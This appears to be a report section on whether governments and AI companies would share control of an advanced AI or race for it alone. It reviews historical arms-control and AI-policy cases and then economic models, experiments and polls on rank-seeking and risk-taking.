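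France and Italy had a smaller quarrel of the same kind. In 1930, Italy demanded the right to a fleet as large as France's, although it could not afford to build one. France refused, and neither country accepted that year's limits on cruisers and destroyers.

The 1922 ratios needed no inspectors because a battleship takes years to build and foreign attachés could watch the shipyards. A battleship's quality was easier to hide. After leaving the treaty, Japan built two giant battleships behind screens, and the Americans did not learn the size of the ships' guns until after the war.

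### Joint ownership of the atom

The closest historical parallel to a shared AI is a plan the United States proposed in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs but did not expect to remain so. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists who ran American wartime research, thought the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. Without a deal, the United States could expect a short monopoly followed by an arms race.

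Officials and scientists worked out the plan in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would also spread the plants among several countries, so that if a government seized those on its own soil, its rivals would have others. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report also called for the authority to be at the forefront of research, because a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a threat. Nuclear energy, like AI, could serve peace or war, and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many such proposals began from this dual nature.

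Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

*The Beginnings of the Cold War* gives two Soviet reasons for refusing the plan. It would have left the United States with a decisive superiority until everyone had worked out the details, and it would have stopped the Soviet nuclear programme. A state could have either reason without wanting to be first for its own sake. If the Soviet Union refused, it could expect to have its own bomb within a few years, and it tested one in August 1949. Accepting would have meant opening its territory to a body in which the United States had most of the votes, and trusting the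 Americans to disarm later.

Both sides also negotiated partly for show. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* cites Soviet documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid careful attention to their position at the United Nations without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that Soviet diplomats had put atomic energy last on a long agenda in Moscow the previous December, perhaps to hide how much the American monopoly worried them. The Americans tested another bomb seventeen days after Baruch's speech, and President Truman told Baruch not to throw away "our gun" until nobody else could arm.

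Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. They could have failed to agree for this reason even if both preferred joint control to an arms race, so the case supports Powell's commitment problem but is weak evidence that either wanted to dominate. The American offer is slight evidence against such a motive, since a country that wanted dominance for its own sake would probably not have offered to hand its monopoly to an international body, even slowly.

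### Half of a Moon landing

Security mattered less in the race to the Moon. On 20 September 1963, President Kennedy told the United Nations that there was room for a joint American and Soviet expedition and asked why the first flight should be a matter of national competition. The two countries would have shared the expense and the credit. Without a deal, each faced an enormous bill with no assurance of being first.

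Kennedy had spoken differently in private. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that the programme's purpose was to get to the Moon ahead of the Russians, and that he was "not that interested in space". He wanted to be first because of what it would prove to the rest of the world about the American system. That reason is instrumental, but it depends entirely on rank. Ten months later he proposed sharing the landing with the Soviets. By then members of Congress were attacking NASA's budget, and a shared landing would have cost less and removed the risk of losing.

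Congress was less willing to share, and barred NASA from spending its budget on a joint landing without congressional consent. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had turned down earlier approaches. His son Sergei later said Khrushchev had feared the Americans would discover how few missiles the Soviet Union had. By Sergei's account, his father was becoming more open to the idea in the autumn of 1963. The proposal ended with Kennedy's death that November.

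This historical case fits a rank preference best, because the terms were equal and a joint landing would not have made either side vulnerable to the other. But Khrushchev's stated worry was military, and members of Congress had the interests of contractors in their districts to consider. The case also shows that a state may not have a single preference, since the president would have accepted a tie that Congress disliked.

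### Equal numbers of missiles

In the early 1960s, the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union was catching up fast, and President Nixon said in January 1969 that he preferred "sufficiency" to superiority as a goal. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two small defensive sites. They also signed an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) that froze the number of missile launchers. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

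The United States gave up the hope of regaining a clear lead, but it had no good alternative. The Soviet Union was adding more than 200 long-range missiles a year, while the United States had no plans for more launchers and doubted that its defences would work. Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, asked in 1974, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" and wondered what anyone could do with it. He later regretted the remark, but it expresses the view that a lead is worth having only while it is useful.

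Other Americans cared about the numbers themselves. The freeze allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The United States had more bombers and more than twice as many warheads, because it was fitting several to each missile. Senator Henry Jackson nevertheless persuaded Congress to ask that no future treaty leave the country with lower limits. In 1974, the two governments agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 launchers each. Like Katō Kanji's followers, Jackson's supporters objected to a ratio that looked inferior. But they also had a strategic argument, because the Soviet Union could eventually fit more warheads to its larger missiles.

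The United States and the Soviet Union went on competing in whatever the agreements left out, such as accuracy and warheads per missile. This broadly fits both Wohlforth's account of rivals seeking status and Jervis's account of rivals who fear each other. In 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty, citing the danger from smaller states. It had accepted being vulnerable to the Soviet Union when that rival was strong, and it withdrew after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A government would behave the same way if it kept to a sharing agreement only while the other side could punish it for breaking the agreement.

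### Chips for China

The United States has unilaterally set a ratio for AI chip sales. A January 2026 Commerce Department rule allowed Nvidia to apply to sell its H200 chip to China only if the total it sent there stayed below half of what it sold to American customers.

US policy changed several times before that rule. In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, but continued to block Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

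A government that valued its lead above everything else would not have allowed the sale of these chips at any price. On $10 billion of sales, the Treasury would collect $2.5 billion. If officials expected the sales to shorten the American lead, they must have valued the lost lead at less than that sum plus the benefit they saw for American firms. But they may not have expected any loss. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which would slow down Chinese chipmakers. He also stressed that China would not get America's best chips. The sales fit badly with a dominance preference but well with ordinary commercial interest. They also fit well with a rank preference, because a government that only wants to be ahead can let its rival buy anything that still leaves the rival behind.

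China's response is harder to explain by income alone. Its developers were short of computing power, yet regulators discouraged them from buying the H20 and questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in the chip. A country that cared only about how much computing power it had should have bought the chips. China apparently preferred to go without them for a time rather than depend on a supplier that could cut it off, and wanted to protect the market for its own chipmakers. It may also not have wanted to be Washington's customer, but fear of dependence is enough to explain the choice.

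Little trade resulted. Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) reported in September that the licensed chips were still not being shipped. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its limits on advanced chips again just before the two presidents met in November. Washington has changed its mind so often that no single decision shows whether it consistently values money or its lead more. The reversals do suggest that it weighs the two against each other, and that a large enough payment can sometimes outweigh the lead.

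### Cooperation without shares

China has made the broadest offer of cooperation on AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and spread access to the technology. Members would get help building their own systems and a seat in a forum, but no fixed share of any particular AI. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI.

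Each country's position suits its place in the race. Without the organisation, the United States could expect to stay ahead and write many of the rules through its companies, while China would remain behind in chips and short of allies. Hosting it would also raise China's standing. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which spreads Chinese influence as well as the benefits.

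During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

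The day after the White House announced the agreement, Trump plainly refused to share AI efforts with China. He said he would rather not integrate the two countries' efforts "because we're leading by a lot", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Reuters, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*, 2026).

Trump gave the American lead as his reason and didn't mention safety or cheating by China. That is consistent with a preference for being first, but also with caring only about resources, since a leader who did would refuse to merge with a distant second if he expected to give more than he got. In Forethought's example, a power that cares only about resources turns down an equal split if it is more than about 92% sure of winning. Nobody had offered Trump specific terms, so we can't tell whether a share that matched the American lead would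 have appealed to him.

He also said that "they" wanted to stop American progress. Reuters takes "they" to mean the Chinese. In the fuller account in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), the remark follows a complaint about people who want to slow AI and compare it to a mortal danger, so he may have meant his critics at home. If he meant China, he had at least a protective reason for suspicion, because a slowdown helps whoever is behind.

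A week later Trump again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary agreement with six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). But he and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and he said afterwards that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails". *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that he gave no details and that China's official account had one line on the matter, about preventing risks and keeping AI "always under human control". The most specific result was announced afterwards by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action. Thorbecke was unimpressed by it. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying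 that this had "nothing to do with competition".

Bessent's phrase probably explains why the leaders could agree. A rule that binds both armies equally doesn't change their ranking, so a government can accept it however much it wants to be first. The rule also requires little trust, because neither government has to give anything up in advance, but that is partly because neither has said how it would check whether the other's weapons have a human in charge. The disputes that do affect the ranking stayed open. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among them.

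### OpenAI's promise in practice

No company has publicly stopped competing in order to help another reach AGI. OpenAI promised to do so if a careful project was likely to succeed within about two years, before OpenAI did. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. By that forecast, Anthropic, a competitor founded on concern for safety, was within the two-year window. OpenAI neither offered to help nor explained why its promise didn't apply.

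OpenAI could answer that it doubted the forecast, that Anthropic did not share its values, or that it expected to reach AGI just as soon itself. The last answer shows why the clause is weak. Several companies are likely to be close to AGI at the same time, and each can believe that it is slightly ahead. OpenAI therefore hasn't clearly broken its promise, but it hasn't given up anything to keep it.

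OpenAI has since changed its view of competition. OpenAI (2026) presents five principles as the guide to its work, the same ones Altman published, and they don't include the old promise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and Brockman propose shared safety standards and a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also write that competition drives progress and helps prevent concentration of power.

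Slowing down together is easier to offer. When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Altman and Musk publicly agreed, the Associated Press reported. Altman then told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Like the Shenzhen understanding, a joint slowdown is compatible with a strong wish to win. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's models for safety problems in 2025, which helped both companies without changing their ranking.

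The closest thing to a real test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then approached Anthropic about a merger that would have put Amodei in charge of both companies. Amodei declined. Sutskever, who was on the board, later testified that he had been unhappy with the idea and that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles.

The merger would have handed the leading AI company to a smaller competitor with a reputation for caution, which is close to what the charter described. But the directors were looking for a way out of a crisis, and within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees were threatening to leave for Microsoft. Amodei turned down a chance to run the leading company, so he can't have wanted that position under all circumstances. He may have declined simply because he doubted that much of the company would remain.

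### Owning part of a rival

Companies share financial gains more readily. Google competes directly with Anthropic, yet by early 2025 it owned about 14% of the company, with no voting rights or board seat. When Anthropic's value rises by a dollar, Google gains 14 cents and the other owners gain 86. If Google subtracted k times the others' gain from its own, as in the formula for relative gains, it would welcome Anthropic's success only if k were below about 0.16. Google also sells Anthropic computing power, so the deal could make sense at a somewhat higher k. Even so, Google would not have funded Anthropic's growth if it hated to see a rival do well.

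Such a stake also insures Google against its own models falling behind Anthropic's, because Google would still own a share of Anthropic's profits. A party with a concave valuation would buy this kind of insurance. But a 14% stake is too small to end the rivalry, because Google still loses 86 cents of every dollar of profit that moves from it to Anthropic.

The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI come closer to dividing a dominant AI. Microsoft's original licence covered OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI, so it excluded the system that might matter most. Under new terms agreed in October 2025, Microsoft took about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit business and kept rights to its models until 2032, including models built after AGI. An independent panel would check any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI.

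OpenAI said it had kept AGI out of the licence to protect its mission, so the exclusion could reflect either safety concerns or a wish for control. It gave the exclusion up when it needed Microsoft's consent to restructure. As with the American chip sales, OpenAI valued what it was holding back highly but was willing to trade it. An American court could enforce the new contract against an ordinary company, but it might not be able to enforce it against the owner of a decisive advantage. The contract also gives Microsoft no vote on how OpenAI uses such an advantage.

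### Where sharing worked and where it failed

| Offer | Could the parties check it? | Did it rank one below another? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty, 1922 | Yes, for the number of ships | Yes, Japan | Accepted, then denounced in 1934 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only after opening up or disarming | Yes, the Soviet Union at first | Refused |
| Joint Moon landing, 1963 | Yes | No | Never agreed |
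| SALT and ABM agreements, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | On some counts | Accepted; the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| H200 sales to China, 2025–26 | Partly | Yes, China | Licensed, but little trade |
| Human control of military AI, 2026 | No method announced | No | Agreed in outline |

Governments have accepted fixed ratios when they could count what the other side had, and have refused when they would have had to trust the other side first. Unequal ratios were possible but fragile. Japan accepted one for twelve years, while it was short of money and moderates ran its navy. Kennedy's Moon proposal is the exception, since it was equal and easy to check but still came to nothing, though his death makes it unclear whether it would have succeeded.

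Rank mattered most where it was visible. Officers and senators fought over ratios that anyone could read in a newspaper, and paid less attention to the balance of accuracy or warheads. A shared AI with a published 60–40 split could provoke a similar dispute, even if it left the partner with the smaller share far richer and safer. A division that gave each partner the larger share of something, such as income for one and the chair for the other, would be harder to see as a defeat.

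Six cases are too few to say more than that with confidence, and they are not a random sample. Negotiators seldom make offers that they expect the other side to refuse, so the record probably contains too few refusals by parties who wanted to stay ahead. The prizes were also limited, since a country that fell behind in battleships could build more, and neither the Moon nor a few hundred extra missiles would have let anyone rule the world. A party that gives up a race for dominant AI may have no second chance, which makes a bad deal more dangerous and a sole victory more tempting than in any of these cases. Nobody has yet offered a government or company an enforceable share of such a system, so none has had to choose between a share and a chance at sole control.

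## Models, experiments and surveys on rank and risk

The closest evidence on whether a state or developer would gamble for sole control of an advanced AI rather than share it comes from people making smaller choices. Economists have modeled when a desire for status should lead someone to gamble. Experimenters have tested what people will risk or give up for a higher rank, and pollsters have asked Americans how much they want their country to lead in AI.

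### Insurance and lottery tickets

In 1948, the economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Insurance appeals to people whose valuation of money is concave, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last, while lottery tickets appeal to people whose valuation is convex. They proposed a curve that is concave at low incomes, convex in the middle and concave again at high incomes. They suggested that the middle is convex because extra money brings less and less satisfaction within one's own class, but a great deal if it is enough to lift someone into a higher one. A worker might therefore insure his house and also bet a little on a prize that would move him into a higher class.

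Their curve depended on absolute wealth. Ray and Robson (2012) point out in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking* that this implies people should lose much of their interest in insurance as a whole society gets richer. In 1992, Arthur Robson modified the theory so that people also cared about their wealth relative to others'. If everyone's wealth doubles, nobody's rank changes, so the same people can keep gambling.

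Robson assumed that each step up in rank adds more satisfaction than the last, so moving from second to first matters more than moving from eleventh to tenth. This may well describe some heads of government. But because the model assumes this preference, it can show only that a desire to be first could cause gambling, not that people have such a desire.

### Two people and one high position

Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, derived a desire to gamble from milder assumptions. They assumed that, at any given status, people value each extra unit of consumption less than the last. They also assumed that the number of high positions is fixed and that high status makes extra consumption more valuable, for example because it gives access to clubs and friends that money alone can't buy.

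Suppose two people, A and B, have 100 units of consumption between them, and one of them must hold the higher of two positions. The person in the lower position gets satisfaction equal to the square root of their consumption, and the person in the higher position gets twice as much satisfaction from the same consumption.

A graph can show A's satisfaction along the bottom and B's up the side. If B has the high position, moving consumption from one person to the other traces a curve that bulges outwards. If A has it, the curve is the mirror image. The two curves cross where each person has a satisfaction of 8.9, with the person in the high position consuming 20 units and the other consuming 80. The outer edge of the two curves together has a dent at this point, because the high position passes from one person to the other.

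A straight line can touch both bulges, passing over the dent between them, and a lottery between the two points it touches can reach any point on the line between them. At each of those two points, one person gets the high position and 80 units, and the other gets the low position and 20. The winner's satisfaction is 17.9 and the loser's is 4.5, so an even draw gives each person an average of 11.2. Both therefore prefer the draw to being equally satisfied for certain, although neither enjoys risk.

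A richer person would have better odds in a draw for the same two prizes, and someone already rich enough would refuse the draw. Becker and colleagues also found that a planner seeking the greatest total satisfaction would choose the same unequal outcome.

Becker and colleagues say that people could still want a lottery if status did not make consumption more valuable, but they would draw only for the position and consume equal amounts. In the example, drawing for the position while each person consumes 50 units gives an average of 10.6, which is most of the gain. The extra 0.6 comes from giving more consumption to the winner, who benefits more from it.

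Two powers sharing an AI could try to satisfy both sides by giving one the chair and the other more of the income. This is the equal point in the graph, and its weakness in the model is that the income goes to whichever party benefits less from it. If the leading power could do more with each additional chip than its partner could, both might prefer to draw lots, with the winner taking the chair and most of the chips. But a government that could make better use of chips when leading would want the lead partly for that reason, so its choice wouldn't prove that it valued being first for its own sake.

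The model also assumes that one of the two people must rank higher. If they could hold the top position jointly, and each got 1.6 times the satisfaction of someone in the low position, 50 units would be worth 11.3 to each of them, and they would prefer sharing to the draw. If the multiple were 1.5, they would still prefer the draw.

### Why equality may not last

Ray and Robson modeled families over many generations. Families invest for their descendants, but each additional dollar returns less than the last, so poor families catch up with rich ones. If nobody gambled, everyone would end up with the same income, and a tiny gain would then lift a person above everyone else.

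For example, suppose everyone consumes 100 units. A bookmaker offers someone a 99% chance of gaining 0.1 units and a 1% chance of losing 9.9. The bet is fair, because the average gain is zero, and it almost guarantees first place if no one else bets. But everyone else has the same incentive, so people in Ray and Robson's model gamble in every generation, even though they have equal wealth and nothing forces them to take risks.

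The gambling is generally wasteful, because people can rise in rank only if others fall, while everybody bears the risk of consuming less. Becker and colleagues found no such waste because they assumed a market in which people pay for high positions. Two governments might create a similar arrangement if the one that came first compensated the other.

The two powers would have no third party to bet against, though. If a bet between them gave one power a 99% chance of pulling slightly ahead, the other would have only a 1% chance of coming out ahead, and would refuse if it cared about rank. A power that wanted to break the tie would have to take its risks elsewhere, perhaps on a research programme outside the shared project. Sharing one AI equally could therefore lead both powers to take risks on developing another.

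### Unequal prizes instead of pride

Hopkins (2018), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, objected that these theories predict that people gamble most where wealth is most equal, and that those in the middle gamble more than others. The evidence he cites suggests the opposite. A survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries found that people took more risks in more unequal countries, and studies of sport and fund management found that competitors who were behind took more risks.

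His explanation separates contestants' starting wealth from the rewards they compete for. In his model, each contestant may gamble with their wealth and then spends part of it on a tournament with ranked rewards. Gambling is more attractive when a little more wealth would move a contestant past more rivals, and when each place is worth more. An extra $1,000 is worth $500 in prizes if it moves someone past ten rivals with prizes $50 apart, or past one rival with prizes $500 apart. As in the earlier models, equal wealth encourages gambling because it puts contestants close together, but unequal rewards also encourage it.

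Hopkins shows that, for some standard valuations, if anyone gambles it is the poorest contestants, because someone who expects a very low reward has the most to gain by moving up. His theory also fits the pattern across countries, because it predicts that very unequal rewards lead people to gamble, which makes wealth unequal. But a correlation between countries can't show that this is the cause.

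Hopkins's 2012 draft of *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour* gives the example of big tennis tournaments, where prize money rises so steeply towards the final that professionals compete fiercely, even if each extra dollar means less to them than the last and they don't care about the title. A state or developer that is behind in AI and takes desperate risks may likewise be responding to a winner-take-all situation rather than a desire to win for its own sake.

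The two explanations differ on whether sharing an AI would reduce competition. Hopkins finds that if rewards are equal enough, people can have almost equal wealth without wanting to gamble. By that reasoning, a contract that divided the AI's benefits equally should reduce competition. But if governments care about rank for itself, the contract would not remove their main reason for competing.

### Rankings that pay nothing

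*Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) tested how rank affects risk-taking among 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Participants made investment decisions. Some learned their rank, and others competed for payments that depended on it. Professionals who were behind took more risk in both cases, but students did so only when rank affected their pay.

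The professionals' reaction to a ranking without prizes is some of the best evidence that people will take risks for rank itself. In Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016), an earlier version of the study with 204 professionals, the rankings were also anonymous, so a high place couldn't impress an employer. The researchers concluded that the professionals wanted to think well of themselves. Adding prize money to the rankings did not make them take more risk.

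Hopkins expects this pattern, in which those at the back gamble most, but here pride was enough to cause it. The result gives little reason to think that a leader would gamble away a secure lead. It also doesn't show that the professionals who were behind would have refused a guaranteed tie, which would have ended their embarrassment without risk.

The difference between the two groups may matter more for AI. Finance attracts competitive people and then ranks them for years, so either selection or experience could explain why the professionals cared about rank. Founders of AI companies have been through much the same process, and benchmarks publicly rank their models by name every few weeks.

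### Half the income, twice the neighbours'

The best-known question about income and rank comes from Sara Solnick and David Hemenway. In 1998 they asked students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. Prices would be the same in both. About half chose the lower income.

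Someone who judges each option by their own income minus k times other people's income should choose the $50,000 only if k is above about 0.29. So half of the respondents seem to have had at least a moderate concern for relative income. But this formula implies no taste for gambling, however large k is.

Some respondents may also have thought that being richer than their neighbours would get them a better house or school, regardless of what the question said about prices. Respondents also did not have to give up any actual pay. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* presents extensive new survey results and rejects the claim that people would give up real income for a higher rank. It adds that people's actual choices show more interest in real income.

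How much people care about rank also depends on what is being ranked. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes later results from Solnick and Hemenway. In 1998, respondents had cared most about rank in attractiveness and intelligence, and least about rank in holidays. In 2005, respondents cared more about rank in public goods than in private ones, and health and safety were among the subjects where it mattered least. By analogy, people who see AI as protection might accept parity, while those who see it as a measure of national intelligence might not. The greater concern for rank in public goods gives some reason to doubt that countries will be less competitive than their citizens.

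Solnick's later research suggests that most people have modest ambitions. The University of Vermont, where she taught, summarised one survey by saying that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", which is a preference for rank rather than dominance.

### Does the other country have to lose?

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) tested whether Americans have a milder form of the preference psychologists call "Vladimir's choice". The name comes from a story in which God offers a Russian peasant named Vladimir any wish, on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much, and Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes so that Ivan will lose both.

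In October 2013, researchers surveyed a representative sample of Americans. Two or three months later, they asked 2,350 of the respondents to rate a trade policy on a four-point scale. Before rating it, some read that the United States would gain jobs and its trading partner would lose them. Others read the reverse, or that both countries would gain jobs. The number of jobs also varied.

Americans strongly favoured their compatriots. Only 22% supported a policy under which one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one. But when the United States gained, what happened to the partner made no difference on average. The mean ratings were 2.78 and 2.74, a gap that chance could easily explain. Mutz and Kim stress in their abstract that some Americans want the partner to lose, which can leave the impression that this is the usual view.

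The average combines two opposite reactions. The earlier survey had measured "social dominance orientation", a preference for hierarchy over equality between groups. People who scored below the median liked the policy better when both countries gained, while people above the median liked it better when the partner lost. Those above the median resemble Vladimir, except that they didn't have to give up anything to see the partner lose.

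Half of the sample also thought that trade created jobs in other countries and destroyed them at home. They too preferred the partner to lose, but perhaps because of this belief rather than a taste for hierarchy. Respondents thought that the United States gained more when its partner lost, even though the policy gave it the same number of jobs either way. Some who seemed to want a relative gain may therefore have believed that it brought a larger absolute one. People who make the same mistake about AI could see a fair agreement as a loss.

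Social dominance is probably the closest thing in this research to wanting one's country to dominate others. Many ordinary people have some of it, and the governments that would negotiate over AI answer both to voters who have it and to voters who don't. But the survey question asked about trading partners, which are a mixed group. Respondents might have been less generous if it had named China, or if the policy had concerned weapons.

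### Officials and officers on an imaginary island

Jonathan Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) reports one of the few experiments on rank with real officials. It compares 77 participants in a Harvard course for senior government and military staff with 64 people of similar background from the Boston area.

Each participant first wrote about a situation at work where they might lose status, one where they might gain it, or a typical day. They then played the "Island Game", starting with half of an island and 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On each turn they could stop and keep the money, or send up to 15 soldiers to capture more land. Anyone who took the whole island would get $200. Renshon had rigged the game so that players kept losing ground, and nobody won.

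Participants who had written about losing status sent more soldiers on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect depended on how much power they had at work. Under the threat of losing status, people with little power wasted more money than average and powerful people wasted less. Renshon found the same pattern with several measures of power, but the 141 participants were split into six groups of only about 23 each.

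Power therefore seems to have protected people from the effect of worrying about status, which counts against the idea that leaders are especially sensitive to rank. Renshon cautions that even heads of state can feel weak, particularly if they think their country is in decline. A government that believed it was losing the AI race might act more like the powerless participants and keep spending on a failing effort.

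The experiment shows how status can prolong a losing contest, but it can't show that anyone would prefer a contest to a fair share, because Renshon didn't offer participants a fair share. He also threatened the participants' own standing among colleagues, and relies on the theory that leaders feel a threat to their country's status as a threat to their own. If leaders feel it less strongly, the experiment overstates the effect on foreign policy.

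### What Americans say about leading in AI

Pollsters have asked directly about AI leadership, including Gallup, which did so in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports on a survey that the Pew Research Center published in July 2026. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast, a new AP-NORC poll finds* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes the most recent results, from a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

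| Poll | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Importance of the US having more advanced AI than other countries | 79% said it was important |
| RAND | Importance of the US being the world leader in AI development and use, on a scale up to 10 | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center | Importance of the US being the world's leader in developing AI | 43% said extremely or very important, and 22% said not too or not at all |
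| Ortutay and Sanders | Importance for the US government of competing with China on AI | Slightly under half said extremely or very important |

Most of the gap between Gallup's 79% and Pew's 43% could come from differences in the answer options rather than a change in opinion. The 35% of Pew's respondents who are in neither of its two groups presumably thought leadership somewhat important or weren't sure. Adding them to the 43% gives 78%, almost the same as Gallup's figure. Most Americans therefore seem to want the lead, but fewer than half want it strongly.

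RAND overstates its survey result by calling it a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public sees AI as a contest that the United States must win. A respondent who gives leadership a 7 out of 10 hasn't said that second place or a tie would be intolerable.

Fear could explain much of the wish to lead. Gallup's 2025 research also found that 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years. In the Pew survey, people who thought China was more advanced in AI outnumbered those who thought the United States was by three to one. Those who thought China was more advanced might want the United States to lead mostly because they don't want it to be behind.

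### What people would give up for the lead

People can easily tell a pollster that AI leadership is important, so questions that ask what they would give up for it are more useful. Gallup asked whether the government should develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing the rules for AI safety and data security. Only 9% agreed, and 11% were unsure. The rest wanted to keep the rules, including 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats.

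The AP-NORC poll of autumn 2026 had a similar result. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control, far more than the share who considered competition with China highly important. Ortutay and Sanders add that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. But respondents rated each aim separately, so a person could call both very important without saying which should come first.

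*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead.

The results probably differ partly because Politico's respondents were told about the prospect of falling behind, while Gallup's were told about weaker rules. The polls also ran more than a year apart and asked about different policies. If the prospect of losing the lead does explain some of the difference, many Americans will accept slower progress as long as no other country overtakes the United States. They might support a joint slowdown with China, which would preserve the ranking, more readily than a unilateral one.

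None of these questions covers a joint project or a guaranteed tie. A respondent who fears a Chinese attack and one who simply wants America to be number one would give the same answers to all of them. To tell the two apart, a pollster could ask people to suppose that inspectors could reliably prevent either country from using AI against the other, then ask whether they would rather share the most advanced system equally or have the United States own it alone. The pollster could also ask about sharing with Britain or Japan, since someone who wanted first place for its own sake should object to that too.

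### From people to governments and companies

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Renshon argues from earlier research that paying participants a moderate sum can change their behaviour, but that raising the sum further usually changes little. This argument is more convincing for an increase from $10 to $100 than for stakes such as a country's independence, which no experimenter can put at risk.

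Larger stakes could weaken the effect of rank or strengthen it. Someone who risks a few dollars to climb a ranking may refuse to risk a fortune for the same pleasure, but leading the world in AI would bring far more glory than topping an anonymous list of investors. The experiments support the idea that people will take small risks for rank, which would be enough for a draw over a 51–49 split. Nothing in them suggests a love of first place strong enough to justify the all-or-nothing gamble in Forethought's example.

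The people who run governments and AI companies are also unusual, and selection can make a rare preference common at the top. Suppose that one person in ten has a strong desire to win, and that such people are three times as likely as others to enter the AI industry and, once in it, three times as likely to reach the top. Half of the industry's leaders would then have that desire. Luck adds to the effect. If a hundred founders bet their companies on a long shot and a hundred others play it safe, the few who end up dominating the industry will probably come from the first group, and they may conclude that betting everything works.

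The finance professionals' reaction to rankings alone fits this argument, but the calm of Renshon's powerful participants goes against it. Those participants were officials who had risen through large bureaucracies, where a steady temperament helps, so they may be a better guide to how people behave in a defence ministry than in a start-up.

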